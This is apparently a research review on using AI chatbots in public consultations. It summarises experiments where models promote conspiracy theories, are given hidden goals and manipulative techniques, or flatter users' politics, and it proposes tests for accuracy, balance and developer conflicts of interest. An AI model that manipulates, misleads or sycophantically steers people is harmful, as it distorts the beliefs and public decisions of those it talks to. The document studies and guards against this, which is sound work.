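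Participants were poor judges of how the model was influencing them. They rated it as about equally unbiased whether it was promoting or refuting a conspiracy theory, and they thought its arguments were better when it was promoting one.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, directly studied manipulative techniques. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. They gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

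Gemini changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much people changed. An organiser who scans transcripts for flattery or false urgency may therefore catch a badly behaved chatbot, but people may have been steered even if the transcript contains neither. The results also varied between countries and subjects, so a chatbot that seems harmless when Americans discuss public policy may not be harmless when Indians discuss health. The control group's cards were one-sided too, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to a one-sided briefing, not how much the one-sidedness itself contributes.

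### When people use a chatbot to look things up

The evidence is more favourable when people use chatbots to learn about an issue. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 UK residents research two political topics each, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes to research both topics, compared with 20 for search engine users. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* sums up their result by saying that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse".

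Researching with either tool also moved people's own political views in a progressive direction, again by about the same amount. Without the search group, this shift could have looked like political bias in the chatbot. Because the search group shifted too, the cause was probably the information available, the questions people chose or the wording of the statements. An organiser could cheaply add a search group to check whether a chatbot is steering people, but the comparison would not reveal a slant shared by websites and the models trained on them.

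In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither prompt changed the result. This seems to contradict the large effects of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found, which is odd because Hackenburg was a lead researcher on both studies.

The study's design may explain this result. The persuasive model argued for or against each position at random, so it would sometimes have pushed people towards the truth and sometimes away from it, and these effects would largely cancel out in the average. The result is therefore good evidence that the prompts didn't make people less accurate overall, but much weaker evidence that a model with a consistent slant would have no effect. People were also looking up facts for themselves, which gave them more control over the conversation than someone has when a chatbot is arguing to persuade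 them.

### Why a consultation is riskier than everyday use

Chatbots that persuade people in experiments may have little effect in ordinary life, because most people don't spend nine minutes arguing with one about tax. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. Some spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

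Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no sign of mass persuasion by AI in the real world, even though the best models beat human experts in experiments. That result comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which matched models against champion debaters and professional canvassers. According to Tadepalli, the models moved people about 5 points further than the humans did.

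This reassurance doesn't extend to consultations. An organiser chooses the subject, pays people to attend and asks them to keep talking until the time is up. A single conversation under these conditions moved people ten times as far as eight weeks of hints. The results also go straight into a decision, before participants have had a month to forget the conversation.

### Testing an AI-assisted consultation

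An organiser can check for most of these problems, though no single check is enough.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. If 1,000 people talked to a chatbot that made claims at the average rate in the persuasion experiments, it would make about 5,600 checkable claims, about 900 of them inaccurate. Current models may do much better, especially when nobody tells them to persuade, but an organiser should measure this for the model it plans to use. Checking 5,600 claims by hand is impractical, but a model could check them all while people check a sample, especially claims that came up often. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search for this, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Restricting the chatbot to a vetted briefing would prevent many mistakes.

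To test for balance, the organiser could have supporters and opponents of a proposal agree beforehand on a list of arguments that anyone judging it ought to hear, then count how many came up in each conversation. The count needs to be per conversation because a sycophantic chatbot might give supporters only the arguments in favour and opponents only the arguments against. Both sides would then get equal space across all the transcripts, even though nobody had heard a balanced case.

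Participants' own ratings are a poor substitute for such a list, as the conspiracy experiments showed. The slant can also be too subtle to spot in a single answer. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by a preliminary estimate of 0.10 standard deviations. The answers almost never included advice on how to vote, and the lean seemed to come from what they emphasised. An organiser should therefore give participants a fresh account, which holds no information about their politics.

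Comparing several companies' models can reveal a slant that belongs to one of them. The six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants found some of them much more enjoyable and convincing than others. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, which is too few to detect a difference unless it is large. An organiser would need about 250 people per model to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two models. Even if the models do have similar effects, they could share a slant, because developers train them on much of the same text and all six could leave out the same argument.

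A discussion run by people provides a more independent comparison. The organiser could randomly assign some participants to moderated groups and others to the chatbot, with the same briefing and the same amount of time. DeliberationBench is a cheaper version, but it compares different people who answered years apart, after very different amounts of preparation. With random assignment, the organiser could also compare what people learned and whether opposing sides moved closer together. To compare participants' reasons, it could ask everyone to write the best argument on each side and have judges score the answers without knowing who had talked to the chatbot. Only a few hundred people would need to meet in groups, so the developer could still use the chatbot for everyone else.

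The remaining check is whether the change survives a good reply. After the chat, participants would read the best case for the other side, with its facts checked, and rate the proposal again. A second group who had not used the chatbot would read the same case, because a good counterargument will move almost anyone. Then

share surviving = gap between the groups after the counterargument / gap before it

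Suppose both groups start at 5, and the chat raises its users to 7. The counterargument then lowers the chat users to 6.2 and the others to 4.4. The gap between the groups has shrunk only from 2 points to 1.8, so 90 per cent of the chatbot's effect has survived, even though the chat users have lost 0.8 of the 2 points they gained.

In the first conspiracy experiment, the model raised belief by 13.6 points, but a correction then lowered it by 19.2, leaving people more sceptical than they had been at the start. The correction was a harsher test than an ordinary counterargument, because participants also learned that the chatbot had misled them. Costello and colleagues did not similarly challenge the people who had moved towards the truth, so we don't know whether their changes of mind would have held up better.

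People may also be swayed by whichever side they heard last. The organiser could check for this by having half of the participants read the opposing case before using the chatbot and the rest read it afterwards. If people's final opinions depend on the order, they don't yet count as considered judgements, whatever the chatbot did. An opinion that survives a counterargument may still be a stubborn prejudice. A counterargument is most informative when it leads people to give up an opinion, because those who drop a view at the first good objection probably held it only because they hadn't heard that objection.

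### When a developer's model explains the developer's rules

Suppose OpenAI invited people to discuss its Model Spec with ChatGPT, or Anthropic invited them to discuss Claude's constitution with Claude. The company would have an interest in the public approving its rules, and it would control the model's training, its instructions and probably the transcripts.

The conversations could favour the developer's rules even if no one at the company acts dishonestly. A developer trains its model to follow the rules and, in Anthropic's case, to understand the reasons behind them. Such a model will probably be better at explaining why the rules are sensible than at arguing against them. Participants might also be reluctant to criticise the rules to a polite assistant that follows them.

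The research already has conflicts of interest of this kind. Google DeepMind employees tested Google's Gemini for manipulation, and one of the researchers who compared chatbots with search engines works at Anthropic, whose Claude was among the models tested. OpenAI used its own models to judge how well its rules matched the public's rankings and to suggest changes to the rules. These conflicts don't make the results wrong. Gemini's results were unflattering, and Akbulut and colleagues published their methods so that others could repeat the tests. But outsiders can repeat an experiment more easily than they can repeat a consultation after the company has changed its rules.

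*DeliberationBench* offers a little reassurance. Six of its 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave, including how they should use people's data, and no company's model clearly pulled people in a different direction from the rest. But these topics were about chatbots in general, not the rules of the company that made the model. The companies also share some interests. All of them might gain if the public worried less about chatbots remembering conversations, so agreement among the six models doesn't rule out a shared bias. *DeliberationBench* therefore treats a departure from the polls as especially worrying if it would benefit the company that made the model.

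Using a competitor's model would remove the most direct conflict of interest but could introduce another, since a rival may gain if the public rejects the rules. It would be better for an independent organisation to choose several models, write their instructions, and publish both the instructions and the anonymised transcripts. The organisation could include the developer's own model and randomly assign participants to models. If approval of the rules were 10 points higher among people who discussed them with the developer's model than among other participants, the developer should not count those extra points as public support.

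Where all AI companies share an interest, the independent organisation would also need moderated groups that deliberate without a chatbot, and a briefing that includes the views of the industry's critics. If those groups wanted stricter limits on memory than the chatbot users did, the organisation should publish both results and find out which arguments the chatbots had left out.
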